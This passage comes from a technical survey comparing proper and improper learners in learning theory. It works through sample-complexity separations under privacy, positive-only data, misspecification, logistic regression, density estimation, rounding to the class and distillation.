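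The successful output therefore only needs to be a mixture of members of H. Drawing one rule and using it for every prediction would not be enough, because rule A alone has a 20% error at the second hospital.

A hospital might still want a rule that gives the same patient the same answer every time. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* shows that converting the mixture into a deterministic rule is computationally hard in general, even when ERM is fast. The hard part is choosing one label for each input so that the errors balance on all k distributions at once. The paper also gives a structural condition under which an efficient conversion exists.

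### Positive examples only

Medical records may list confirmed cases of a disease but not healthy people. In positive-only learning, the examples come only from the part of the distribution that the target labels 1, but the learner's error counts mistakes on the whole distribution. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that there is a class of just two hypotheses that no proper learner can learn in this setting.

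The domain is {0, 1, 2}, and each hypothesis is the set of points that it labels 1. The class contains {0, 1} and {0, 2}. Consider two problems:

- The target is {0, 1}, and the distribution is split equally between the points 0 and 2.
- The target is {0, 2}, and the distribution is split equally between the points 0 and 1.

In both problems, every positive example is the point 0, so more data never helps. The wrong hypothesis has an error of 50%, and however the learner randomizes between the two hypotheses, it returns the wrong one at least half the time on one of the problems. An improper learner can return {0}, which makes no errors on either problem.

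The set {0} is the closure of the sample, the intersection of all hypotheses that contain every example. The standard improper learner returns the closure. It never produces a false positive, because the target is one of the intersected sets, and it succeeds exactly when the class of all finite intersections of hypotheses has finite VC dimension. For halfspaces in the plane, these intersections include all convex polygons, so the dimension is infinite and positive examples are not enough even for an improper learner.

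A proper learner can return the closure only if the closure belongs to H. In 1987 Balas Natarajan proved that proper learning without false positives requires this, and conjectured that proper learning with some false positives does too. Ben-David and colleagues disproved the conjecture with the class that contains {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. After seeing both 1 and 2, a proper learner cannot return their closure, {1, 2}, because it is not in the class. It can instead choose i at random from a long list and return {1, 2, i}. The extra point is probably wrong, but any particular point is unlikely to be chosen, so the expected probability of a false positive is small.

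Their characterization generalizes this idea. A class is properly learnable from positive examples if and only if it has finite VC dimension and satisfies a condition called uniform exterior separability. The condition requires that for every η > 0, a single list length M suffices for every finite, nonempty set of positive examples that some hypothesis contains. For each such set, there must be a list of M hypotheses that all contain the examples, and each point outside the examples' closure must belong to at most a fraction η of the list. The three-point class fails because in any list of its hypotheses, either 1 or 2 belongs to at least half of them.

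Given enough examples to control the false negatives, the learner draws one hypothesis from the list and keeps it. If η = εδ/4, the false positives exceed ε/2 with probability at most δ/2. For an error of 5% with 99% confidence, η is 1/8,000, so in the class above a list of 8,000 hypotheses is enough, and choosing one takes about 13 random bits.

Ben-David and colleagues also found a class that a randomized proper learner can learn but no deterministic proper learner can. Multi-distribution learning requires a mixture, but here a single randomly drawn hypothesis is enough, because the guarantee concerns one unknown target and a randomly chosen false positive is unlikely to matter for that target.

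### Privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the output. In its pure form with parameter α, a learner A must satisfy

Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^α · Pr[A(S′) ∈ T]

for every set T of possible outputs and any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example. Authors usually write ε for α.

Under this condition, Amos Beimel, Hai Brenner, Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Kobbi Nissim (2014) separated proper from improper learning for point functions, which each label exactly one of N points as 1. A proper learner needs a number of examples that grows with log N, while an improper learner can succeed with a number independent of N.

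The lower bound follows from samples in which every example is the same point with label 1. If that point is j, a proper learner with 99% confidence must return the point function for j with probability at least 0.99. Changing all n examples from j to another point i can reduce this probability by a factor of at most e^(αn). On the sample for i, the learner therefore returns each of the N−1 wrong functions with probability at least 0.99·e^(−αn). These probabilities must add up to at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln(99(N−1))/α. With α = 0.1, that is 185 examples for a million points and 323 for a trillion. If the distribution gives the point labeled 1 a probability of about 2ε, the requirement rises to order log(N)/(αε).

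An improper learner can avoid this by returning functions that label many points 1. Before looking at the data, it draws 400 functions, each of which labels each point 1 independently with probability 2.5%. Each function has a 2.5% chance of labeling the target point correctly, and at least half the time its errors on the other points have a total probability of at most 5%. With probability above 99%, at least one of the 400 functions therefore has an error of 5% or less. The learner then uses the data to select a good function privately, which takes a number of examples that depends on the number of candidates but not on N. A list of 400 point functions drawn in advance would almost certainly miss the target.

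The separation depends on the privacy condition. Approximate differential privacy adds a small constant to the right-hand side of the inequality. In 2013 Beimel, Nissim and Uri Stemmer showed that under this condition a proper learner for point functions needs a number of examples that does not depend on N. The learner can count the positive examples, add noise to the count, and output their common point only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold. A point that occurs once in the data has a tiny chance of being output, which the added constant permits.

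### Queries that make properness cheap

More informative data can have the opposite effect. In active learning with membership queries, the learner can ask for the label of any input it constructs. For a threshold on an interval, binary search halves the uncertainty with each query, so the error falls exponentially. In *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, Wang and Dughmi (2026) prove that halfspaces in the plane also allow an exponential rate. A learner that may query only points from a given unlabeled sample needs at least order 1/ε labels for the same class.

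They also argue that improper output does not improve such a rate for a class of finite VC dimension in the realizable case. Unlabeled points do not count as queries, so a proper learner can first draw m of them, with m of order (d/ε)·log(1/ε). With that many points, any two members of H that agree on all of them probably disagree on at most a fraction ε of the distribution. The proper learner then runs the improper learner on the uniform distribution over these m points, with a target error below 1/m. A single mistake would exceed that error, so the improper learner must label all m points correctly. The proper learner can then return any member of H that gives them the same labels.

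When error falls exponentially with the number of queries, reaching the smaller target error requires few extra queries. If ε is 0.1% and d = 1, m is about 7,000, ignoring constants, and the number of queries grows by a factor of ln 7,000 / ln 1,000, or about 1.28. In ordinary learning, an error of 1/m requires about m examples, so the same conversion multiplies the number of examples by a factor of log(1/ε). The conversion can still take a lot of computing time, because finding a member of H that matches the labels can be slow, as it is for small decision trees.

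## Misspecified problems: when the best predictor lies between members of the class

In a misspecified problem, a predictor between two members of the class can be better than both. A proper learner has to choose one of them, and if the data do not clearly show which is better, it risks choosing the worse one.

### Betting on a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads (1) with probability 0.55 and tails (0) otherwise. The class contains only the constant predictions 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Always predicting 1 has an expected loss of 0.45, and always predicting 0 has an expected loss of 0.55. Predicting 1/2 has a loss of 0.25, because it is off by 1/2 on every toss.

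A proper learner must choose one side. If it is given 100 tosses and picks the side that came up more often, breaking ties at random, it picks the wrong side about 16% of the time. A wrong choice has a risk 0.10 higher than the best member's, so the learner's expected excess risk is about 0.016.

Other proper learners face the same difficulty. Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014), in *Logistic Regression*, prove that telling a coin of bias p from one of bias p + ε with 75% reliability takes at least p/(16ε²) tosses, for p up to 1/2. If the bias is either 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ, finding out which therefore takes order 1/γ² tosses, and choosing the wrong side adds 2γ to the expected loss. With m tosses, the hardest coins have γ of order 1/√m and give any proper learner an expected excess loss of the same order. For the majority rule, the worst-case expected excess loss is about 0.17/√m.

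This rate describes the hardest coin for each number of tosses. For a fixed coin, the risk falls much faster. With 1,000 tosses of the 0.55 coin, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Hanneke and Xu prove that in classification, for every finite class and any fixed distribution, the expected excess risk of ERM falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the distribution.

Always predicting 1/2 works poorly on some coins. On a two-headed coin it loses 0.25, while the best member loses nothing. An improper learner can instead predict the share of heads it has seen. After m tosses of any coin, its expected loss exceeds that of the best member by at most 1/(4m(m+1)), which is about 0.000025 for 100 tosses. On the 0.55 coin its expected loss is about 0.25, far below that of the best member.

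The improvement comes from averaging the predictions. For any two predictors f and g under squared loss,

loss of (f+g)/2 = (loss of f + loss of g)/2 − (mean squared difference between f and g)/4

The last term does not apply to a mixture that draws 0 or 1 afresh for each toss, and with equal weights the mixture's expected loss is 0.50. The last term also depends on the curvature of the loss. Under absolute loss, which is not curved, predicting 1/2 has an expected loss of 0.50, and always predicting 1 is still the best choice.

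The number of examples a proper learner needs also depends on whether the class is convex, meaning that it contains all weighted averages of its members. If the class contained every constant from 0 to 1, the learner that returns the share of heads would be proper. In 1998 Wee Sun Lee, Peter Bartlett and Robert Williamson proved that under squared loss a proper learner needs order 1/ε² examples for a class that is not even approximately convex, but only about 1/ε for a convex class of limited complexity.

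### Choosing among many predictors

For a class of N predictors with values between 0 and 1, the best guarantee for a proper learner under squared loss is an excess risk of order √(log N / m), where m is the number of examples. An improper learner can achieve order log N / m. With 1,000 predictors and 10,000 examples, the two bounds are about 0.026 and 0.0007, ignoring constants.

Jean-Yves Audibert's star algorithm, published in 2007, achieves the improper rate with high probability:

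1. Find the member with the smallest training loss, the leader.
2. For every other member, consider all weighted averages of that member and the leader.
3. Among all these averages, return the one with the smallest training loss.

The averages form line segments that meet at the leader, like the rays of a star. The coin problem has only one segment, and the algorithm returns the share of heads.

A rough calculation shows where the faster rate comes from. Let s = √(log N / m), and let Δ be the typical difference between the predictions of the leader and the best member. Predictors that nearly agree have nearly equal losses, so the sample estimate of the difference between their losses is off by at most about Δs. A proper learner's loss may exceed the best member's by that much, which is about s when Δ is close to 1. Averaging the two predictors recovers Δ²/4, so the improper learner's excess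 loss is at most about Δs − Δ²/4. This is never more than s², or log N / m, because the possible error is small when Δ is small, and the gain from averaging outgrows it as Δ increases.

The algorithm searches only the segments through the leader because the set of all weighted averages of N members is much larger. A learner that minimized training loss over that whole set could overfit and achieve only a rate of 1/√m.

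Vladimir Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm, from the 1990s, uses all the members at once. It works in rounds, and in each round it combines the members' predictions with weights that shrink exponentially with their past losses. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, state its guarantee for losses with a property called η-mixability. For any weights on the members, there must be a single prediction z such that, whatever the outcome,

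e^(−η · loss of z) ≥ weighted average of e^(−η · loss of each member)

The algorithm's total loss then exceeds that of the best member by at most ln(N)/η, regardless of the number of rounds. Averaging its predictors over m rounds gives an expected excess risk of order log N / m. But Audibert showed that the excess risk of such an average can still be of order 1/√m on an unlucky sample, a problem the star algorithm avoids.

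### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting the probability of a label. A linear predictor with weights w computes a score w·x from the input x and turns it into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) of label 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. Suppose x has r coordinates and length at most 1, and w has length at most B. The bound B limits how close the predicted probability can get to 0 or 1. With B = 10, the highest possible probability is 99.995%.

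A proper learner must return one weight vector. If you average the probabilities that two weight vectors predict at each input, usually no single weight vector produces the result, so this class is not convex as a set of functions from inputs to probabilities.

Gradient descent guarantees a proper learner an excess risk of order B/√m. A method that exploits the curvature of the loss guarantees about r·e^B/m, which is better only when m is exponentially large in B. In 2012 Brendan McMahan and Matthew Streeter asked whether a learner could keep the rate 1/m without the exponential factor. Hazan and colleagues showed that proper learners cannot. With two or more inputs and m at most of order e^B, every proper learner has an expected excess risk of at least order √(B/m) on some distribution. With one input, the best rate in m is m^(−2/3).

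The proof for two inputs constructs a problem in which learning requires detecting which way a coin is biased. One common example pushes the weights into a region where the predictor is confidently wrong on two rare examples. The logistic loss is almost a straight line in that region, so tilting the weights toward one rare example lowers its loss and raises the other's by nearly the same amount. The best tilt therefore depends on which of the two is slightly more frequent. Only about one example in B is rare, so identifying the more frequent one when the difference is ε takes order B/ε² examples instead of 1/ε².

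Foster and colleagues avoid this bound with an improper learner that averages the members' probabilities. In a finite class of N members, the learner weights each member by the product of the probabilities that member gave to all past labels. The product of the learner's probabilities over all rounds then equals the plain average of the members' products. That average is at least 1/N times the largest product, so the learner's total logarithmic loss is at most ln N above the best member's. For weight vectors of length up to B, a grid of about (Bm)^r vectors is fine enough to represent all of them, so ln N is about r ln(Bm).

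Foster and colleagues prove a total excess loss of order r log(Bm) over m rounds. For independent examples, they use a further construction to obtain an excess risk of order r log(Bm)/m with high probability, apart from factors that depend on δ. The dependence on B falls from e^B to log B, and they show that the logarithm is necessary for most values of B.

Averaging over all weight vectors takes polynomial time, but Foster and colleagues say their algorithm is not practical. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) replaces it with an improper algorithm that needs much less computation, but whose bound grows in proportion to B instead of log B. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) needs only two regularized logistic regression fits for each prediction. One fit adds the new input to the data with label 1, and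 the other adds it with label 0. The prediction takes the probability that each fit gives to its added label and rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The excess risk is of order (r + B²)/m.

| Learner | Order of the excess risk | For r = 2, B = 10, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proper, by gradient descent | B/√m | 0.10 |
| Proper, using curvature | r·e^B/m | 4.4 |
| Any proper learner, lower bound | √(B/m) | 0.032 |
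| Improper, two fits per prediction | (r + B²)/m | 0.010 |
| Improper, average over all weights | r ln(Bm)/m | 0.0023 |

These values ignore constants and some logarithmic factors. The second bound is useless at this sample size, since predicting 1/2 for every input has a loss of only 0.69.

### Classification when every rule errs

The loss that counts mistakes in classification has no curvature to exploit, which fits with ERM being optimal in the worst misspecified case. In that case, ERM's excess risk for a class of VC dimension d is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/m).

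The worst case is one in which even the best member errs often. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, treat the error τ of the best member as a parameter and find a gap. For τ between order d log(m/d)/m and a small constant, there are classes on which every proper learner has, with probability at least 1/16, an excess risk of at least order

√(τ d ln(1/τ) / m)

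They also give an improper learner whose excess risk has the main term √(τ(d + ln(1/δ))/m), without the factor √(ln(1/τ)). That factor is about 2.1 when the best member's error τ is 1% and about 3.0 when τ is 0.01%. Because this term is proportional to 1/√m, a proper learner needs about ln(1/τ) times as many examples to reach the same excess risk, which is about 4.6 times as many when τ is 1%.

The hard class is defined on about d/τ points, and each hypothesis labels exactly d of them 0. The true label is 1 everywhere. With 1,000 points and d = 10, for example, ten secret points might be 20% less likely than the others. The best hypothesis puts its ten errors on those points. In a sample of 100,000, an ordinary point appears about 100 times and a secret one about 80 times. By chance, about 20 of the 990 ordinary points also appear 80 times or fewer, so the ten rarest points in the sample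 are mostly ordinary ones. The logarithm arises because more points look rare by accident when there are more points to search. An improper learner can label every point 1 and make no errors.

For general classes, the improper learner of Hanneke and colleagues uses disagreement, like the star algorithm. It searches for two near-best classifiers that disagree on at least a fraction τ/ln(1/τ) of the inputs, up to a constant. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so errors are more common on these inputs than elsewhere. The learner sets these inputs aside and repeats the search on the rest. After order ln(1/τ)·ln ln(1/τ) rounds, the best error on the remaining inputs falls to about τ/ln(1/τ), low enough to cancel the logarithm in the bound for ERM. If no such pair exists in some round, the near-best classifiers are so similar that ERM avoids the logarithm anyway.

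The learner then trains one ERM on the inputs it set aside and another on the remaining ones. For a new input, it checks whether any pair disagrees and predicts with the corresponding ERM. The resulting predictor usually lies outside the class because it uses different members in different regions.

The guarantee has a second term, of order ln⁵(m/d)·(d + ln(1/δ))/m. With d = 10 and 100,000 examples, and ignoring constants, this term alone is above 6, so the bound is uninformative. At τ = 1%, the second term drops below the main term only after about 10^19 examples. The theorem establishes that properness adds a logarithmic factor in principle, but does not show that this algorithm would beat ERM on a data set of ordinary size.

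### Labels that are predictable but not by the class

A problem can be misspecified even without noise. A detailed medical scan may show whether a patient has a certain abnormality, even if no rule in the class labels every scan correctly. In such problems every input has one fixed label, and the gap between proper and improper learners can be much larger than logarithmic.

The coin example shows why. Suppose input A always has label 1 and appears with probability 0.55, input B always has label 0 and appears with probability 0.45, and the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1". A proper learner must again determine which input is more common, and with 100 examples it chooses the worse function about 16% of the time. An improper learner can memorize the two labels and make no mistakes.

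*The Sample Complexity of Agnostic Learning Under Deterministic Labels* (Ben-David and Urner, 2014) proves that, when labels are deterministic, for every d there are classes of VC dimension d that can be learned from about d/ε examples, although any proper learner needs order d/ε². At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, a proper learner needs 100 times as many examples.

Memorization alone works poorly if there are many inputs to memorize. In November 2026, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* combined it with ERM. The learner returns the recorded label for any input in its sample and the ERM's prediction for every other input. The number of examples depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two members differ. For finite K and fixed δ, order

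K^(1/3) d^(2/3) / ε

examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes no learner can do with fewer. The earlier bound grew in proportion to K. For a class of two rules that differ on 1,000 inputs, the explicit bound is about 7,200 examples for an excess error of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

The cube root comes from balancing the number of examples needed to identify the better rule against the number needed to memorize enough labels. Suppose two rules disagree on K inputs of total probability q, and one rule is right on a fraction 1/2 + γ of them. Choosing the wrong rule adds about qγ to the error, which matters only if qγ is at least about ε. Among m examples, about mq fall on the disputed inputs. The learner can identify the better rule once mq reaches order 1/γ², and its memorized labels make up for a wrong choice once mq reaches order γK. Either is enough, so the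 hardest case is when the two thresholds are equal, at γ = K^(−1/3). Then mq is K^(2/3), and with q = ε/γ this gives m = K^(1/3)/ε.

### Estimating a distribution

The examples so far concern excess risk, which shrinks as the data grow. When the learner estimates a distribution, requiring an answer from the class can leave it with a multiple of the best member's error, however much data it has. Fitting a policy to an expert from outside the expert class is a related problem, since a policy can be a distribution over actions.

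The learner has N candidate distributions and samples from an unknown distribution p. It measures distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the closest candidate is at distance opt from p, the learner must, with high probability, return a distribution within α·opt + ε of p. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019) showed in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* that the best possible factor α is 3 for proper learners and 2 for improper ones. These factors hold for finite classes when the number of samples does not grow with the size of the domain. On a finite domain X, a learner with on the order of |X|/ε² samples can estimate p directly and achieve a factor of 1.

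The restriction on samples matters because the learner cannot measure how far any candidate is from p. On a large domain, the samples almost never include the same point twice, so the learner cannot tell whether p is smooth or full of tiny gaps and spikes. It can only estimate the probabilities of a limited number of events.

The proper method, which Yannis Yatracos introduced in 1985, compares two candidates q₁ and q₂ on the event A, the set of points to which q₁ gives more probability than q₂. The learner estimates p(A) and picks the candidate whose probability for A is closer. Suppose q₁ is the better candidate but the learner picks q₂. Then both give A a probability within opt of p(A), apart from sampling error, so they are within 2·opt of each other on A. The distance between q₁ and q₂ equals their difference on A, so q₂ is within opt + 2·opt = 3·opt of p, again apart from sampling error.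 For N candidates, the learner uses one such event for each pair, and on the order of log(N/δ)/ε² samples are enough.

An example shows why a proper learner cannot do better. Take a trillion points, split into equal halves A and B. Compared with the uniform distribution, q₁ gives each point in A 2% more probability and each point in B 2% less, and q₂ does the reverse. To make p, start from q₁ and randomly choose about 2% of the points in each half, then reduce the probability of the chosen points in A to zero and double that of the chosen points in B. This p gives each half a probability of 1/2, and is 1% away from q₁ and about 2.9% away from q₂.

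Starting from q₂ and swapping the roles of A and B gives a second distribution, which is close to q₂ and far from q₁. With 10,000 samples, the chance of seeing any point twice is about 0.005%, and without repeats the two cases look identical. A proper learner therefore picks the distant candidate at least half the time in one of the two cases. The average of q₁ and q₂ is the uniform distribution, which is about 2% from the truth in both cases. Making the 2% smaller brings the proper learner's ratio as close to 3 as desired.

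*Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) finds the same constant in regression. Some proper learner achieves a factor of 3 for every distribution, and no proper learner can guarantee a smaller factor, even if its estimation error is allowed to shrink arbitrarily slowly.

### Beyond averages of the candidates

An average is enough for the factor of 2 with two candidates, but not with more. In *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?*, Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2025) proved that the best factor achievable by learners restricted to weighted averages of the N candidates is 3 − 2/N, which is 2 for two candidates, 2.8 for ten and 2.98 for a hundred. In the hard case, all the candidates but one are three times as far from p as the best, and the learner can do no better than weight all N equally. Aamand and colleagues also found and repaired an error in the 2019 proof that 3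 is the limit for proper learners.

To reach a factor of 2 in general, Bousquet, Kane and Moran look for a distribution q that is at least as close to every candidate as p is, up to ε. Such a q exists because p itself qualifies. If q* is the best candidate, the distance from p to q is at most the distance from p to q* plus the distance from q* to q, which is at most 2·opt + ε. The learner does not know p's distances to the candidates, so one of their methods starts with low guesses. Whenever no distribution is within the guessed distance of every candidate, the method finds events whose probabilities under p show that some guess is too low, and raises that guess by at least ε. Distances never exceed 1, so the method stops after at most N/ε steps.

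The 2019 algorithms needed either about √N/ε^(5/2) samples or a number that grew with log|X|. A 2021 algorithm reduced this to about log N/ε², but its running time still grew with the size of the domain. In *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection* (November 2026), Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar gave a learner for countable domains that avoids both drawbacks. The learner needs on the order of log(N/δ)/ε² samples, like Yatracos's proper method, and its expected running time is about (N/ε² + 1/ε⁴)·log(N/δ), up to further logarithmic factors, regardless of the domain's size.

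Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate. In each round, it computes a weighted quantile of the candidates' probabilities at each point, much like a weighted median. It then raises the weights of the candidates that seem farther from this result than from p. It outputs an average of the results over all rounds, rescaled to total probability 1. A pointwise quantile of several distributions need not be a weighted average of them, so the limit of 3 − 2/N does not apply.

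Proper selection remains somewhat faster. Kale and colleagues report that the proper learner in *Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians* (2026), which has a factor of 3, runs in time of order N log(N/δ)/ε², without the 1/ε⁴ term in the improper learner's running time. For this problem, the improper learner therefore needs at most a constant factor more samples than the proper one, and little more time once N is larger than about 1/ε².

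## Turning an improper predictor into a member of the class

Someone who needs a member of H can use an improper learner and then replace its output with the closest member of H. In a realizable problem with a known input distribution, this at most doubles the error. If the distribution is unknown, the replacement may be much worse than the original. Finding the replacement can take too long even when the distribution is known.

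### Rounding to the nearest member

Let f be the improper predictor and h* the member of H that makes no errors. The disagreement between two rules is the probability that they give different predictions on a fresh input. Rounding returns the member h that disagrees least with f, and its error satisfies

error of h ≤ (disagreement of h and f) + (error of f) ≤ (disagreement of h* and f) + (error of f) = 2 × (error of f)

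The first step follows from the triangle inequality, because wherever h is wrong, either h differs from f or f is also wrong. The second holds because h is at least as close to f as h* is. The last holds because h* is always right, so h* disagrees with f exactly where f is wrong.

The factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. Suppose f is wrong on 5% of inputs, and some member of H makes the same errors and is also wrong on another 5%. That member is as close to f as h* is, so rounding may return it, and its error is 10%.

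In their 2025 work on unlabeled data, Asilis and colleagues apply this argument, which they credit to Tosca Lechner, to distribution-fixed learning. The learner receives the input distribution D along with the labeled examples, but it must do well for every D. An older model, which *Relatively Smart* (2026) traces to a 1991 paper by Benedek and Itai, covers only one particular D.

A proper learner that knows the distribution D needs few examples to learn the Cantor class. With 185 examples, the improper learner has an error of at most 2.5% with 99% confidence. If it returns "star everywhere", rounding gives a rule that returns star on all but the least likely half of the points, and this rule's error is at most 5%. The same 185 examples are enough for a domain of any size, whereas a proper learner that does not know D needs more examples as the domain grows.

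The argument covers any loss that is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric, is zero only for equal labels and satisfies the triangle inequality. Zero-one loss and absolute error are metrics. Squared error is not, because the loss between 0 and 1 is 1, while the losses from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1 add up to only 1/2. Squared error does satisfy a weaker form of the triangle inequality, which gives a factor of 4 instead of 2.

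### When the distribution is unknown

A learner that does not know D can use unlabeled inputs to estimate how often each rule disagrees with f, since this only requires comparing their predictions. For a class of 1,000 rules, about 61,000 inputs are enough to estimate every disagreement rate to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. Rounding with these estimates adds at most two percentage points to the earlier bound.

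For an infinite class H with two labels, the sets on which its members disagree with f have the same VC dimension d as H. So if f has error at most ε, order (d/ε)·log(1/ε) unlabeled inputs are enough to keep the rounded rule's error at order ε. Wang and Dughmi's conversion for membership queries is the special case in which f labels the whole unlabeled sample correctly, so some member of H agrees with f on every input in it.

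With many labels, the graph dimension replaces the VC dimension, and it can be infinite even if the class is learnable. In the joined Cantor class, the samples on which a proper learner fails contain only star labels, so a labeled example gives no more information than an unlabeled one. If no number of labeled examples is enough for a proper learner, adding unlabeled examples therefore won't be enough either.

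The learner may need to know D only as far as it matters for H. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023) proves that with two labels, a class is learnable exactly when a learner can use unlabeled data to infer D as far as it matters for that class, in a suitable sense. Asilis and colleagues point out that such conditions can't characterize proper learning with many labels, because if a class meets one of them, so does every subset of the class, while a properly learnable class can have subsets that aren't properly learnable.

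### Misspecified problems and slow searches

If even the best member of H makes errors, the same two steps give

error of h ≤ (smallest error in H) + 2 × (error of f)

This bound is good when f is much more accurate than anything in H. The interval from 10 to 60 degrees makes no errors on the component that fails in the cold, so rounding it to a threshold gives the best threshold, with an error of 10%. But an improper learner usually guarantees only that f is about as good as the best member of H. The bound is then three times the smallest error in H, and rounding can produce an error that large. Suppose the correct label is 0 on ten equally likely inputs. One member of H predicts 1 only on the first input, f predicts 1 only on the second, and another member predicts 1 on the second, third and fourth. Both members differ from f on two inputs, so rounding may return the one with an error of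 30% instead of the one with an error of 10%.

Knowing D can't remove a proper learner's disadvantage in misspecified problems. The biased coin has no inputs, so there is no input distribution to know. The share of heads is still a much better prediction than any a proper learner can return, and rounding it to 0 or 1 gives the majority rule again. Asilis and colleagues prove their results only for realizable problems.

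Finding the nearest member of the class can be as hard as proper learning itself. In the reduction from graph coloring, we write the list of examples, so we know the distribution. We also know a perfect improper predictor, the AND of the clauses (x_i or x_j) over all edges. If the graph has a 3-coloring, the 3-term DNF nearest to this predictor fits the whole list, and we can read a coloring off it. A fast way to find the nearest member would therefore solve 3-coloring, which is NP-complete.

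### An optimal proper learner when the distribution is known

Rounding shows that a good proper learner exists when D is known, but it starts from an improper learner that may be very complicated. Asilis and colleagues also found a proper learner with a simpler form, which they call distributional regularization. Ordinary regularization scores each hypothesis, whereas here the designer scores each probability distribution over H, and the scores may depend on D. The learner chooses a distribution with the lowest score among those that put all their weight on hypotheses that fit the data. It can then draw a single hypothesis from that distribution and keep it.

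When the domain and label set are finite and the loss is a metric with values between 0 and 1, some learner of this form has expected error at most twice the lowest that any learner, proper or improper, can guarantee. The factor of two does not depend on the size of the domain or label set. Asilis and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to infinite domains, and leave open whether it holds with high probability as well as in expectation.

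The proof starts with the case where the target is drawn from a known prior distribution over H. After seeing the data, the learner draws a hypothesis from the posterior, the prior restricted to the hypotheses that fit the data and rescaled. Suppose the posterior gives a new input the label "cat" with probability 90% and "dog" with probability 10%. The best prediction is "cat", which is wrong 10% of the time. The drawn hypothesis is wrong when its label differs from the target's, which happens 18% of the time. By the triangle inequality, its expected loss is never more than twice that of the best prediction. The minimax theorem of game theory then turns a good response to every prior into one randomized proper learner that works for every target.

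Knowing D does much less for improper learners. Let m(ε, δ) be the sample complexity of a class without knowledge of D, and m_D(ε, δ) the sample complexity when the learner is told D. For any loss between 0 and 1, metric or not, and any domain and label set, Asilis and colleagues prove that

m_D(ε, δ) ≤ m(ε, δ) ≤ C · m_D(ε/11, ε/11) · log(1/δ)

for some constant C. For expected error, a learner without D needs at most as many examples to reach ε as one with D needs to reach ε/e, or about 0.37ε.

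The proof uses the learner that requires D to build one that doesn't. Given m−1 labeled examples and one new input, the new learner uses the uniform distribution on these m points in place of D. It draws m−1 examples with replacement from the labeled ones and runs the original learner on them. If the m−1 draws were from all m points, they would miss the new input with probability at least 1/e, so always leaving it out raises the average error by a factor of at most e.

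The invented distribution changes with each new input, and the learner's rule may change with it. The combined predictor can therefore be improper even if every run returns a member of H. In the Cantor class, each run on a sample labelled only with stars can return a rule that labels the new input with a star, so the combined predictor gives a star everywhere.

### Drawing one voter or projecting the vote

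When the improper predictor is a majority vote among members of H, two conversions work without knowledge of D. The one that needs less computation is to draw a voter at random and keep it. Its expected error is the average error of the voters, and its error exceeds twice that average with probability at most one half. If the learner draws seven voters, at least one has error within twice the average with probability above 99%, and the learner can use fresh labeled examples to find a good one.

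The voters' average error can be far higher than the error of their vote. For example, a vote of three different coupon rules can always be right even though each rule has an error of 1/n. A voter drawn from an optimal vote of ERMs has only the guarantee of a single ERM, including the logarithmic factor. A draw from the posterior has a better guarantee because the target has the same distribution as the draw, which need not be true of the voters in an ensemble. Keeping one voter can also fail when the rule has to do well on several distributions, as Zhang and colleagues' lower bound for single members of H shows.

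The other conversion is the projection used for binary classes. The projected rule follows the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the voters dissent, where k is the projection number. It errs only where at least 1/k of the voters err, so its error is at most k times their average error, and often much less. For intervals, k is 3. Suppose four intervals are each wrong on a different 1% of inputs. At most one of the four dissents on any input, so the projected interval follows the majority everywhere and makes no errors, while a randomly drawn one has an error of 1%. In the coupon class, k is n+1, so the projected rule need not follow the majority where one of three voters dissents, and it may be no better than a random voter.

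| Conversion | What it needs | Guarantee in a realizable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest member | The input distribution or enough unlabeled data, and a search over H | At most twice the error of the improper predictor |
| Keep a random voter | Nothing further | Expected error equal to the voters' average |
| Project the vote | A finite projection number k, and a search over H | Error at most the probability that 1/k or more of the voters err |

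### Distillation

Engineers often convert predictors by distillation, which replaces a large model with a smaller or more readable one. They commonly use the large model to label inputs, then fit the new model to those labels. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines a version of PAC learning for this task. The learner receives the source model and random inputs, and must return a member of a target class whose predictions rarely differ from the source model's.

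This is never harder than learning from the source's labels, because the learner can compute the labels itself, and it can be much easier. For finite or countable classes, Boix-Adserà proves that whenever distillation to arbitrary accuracy is possible, on the order of log(1/δ)/ε inputs are enough, however complex the classes are. For example, suppose the source is "always 1" and the target class consists of thresholds at whole-number temperatures. The learner can put the threshold just above the hottest input in its sample. As in the earlier calculations, 93 inputs are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence.

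If no member of the target class closely matches the source, the learner's error is compared with that of the best member, and the number of inputs needed can rise to order 1/ε². For example, in the earlier problem with two inputs and only the rules "always 0" and "always 1", a proper learner given both labels must still determine which input is more common.

*Comparative Learning* (Hu and Peale, 2022) introduced a problem in which a rule from a source class labels the data and the learner competes with the best rule in a benchmark class. The learner sees labeled examples but not the source rule. For two labels, the number of examples needed depends on the mutual VC dimension v, the size of the largest set that both classes can label in every way. An improper learner needs at least order (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples, and order (v + log(1/δ))/ε² are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

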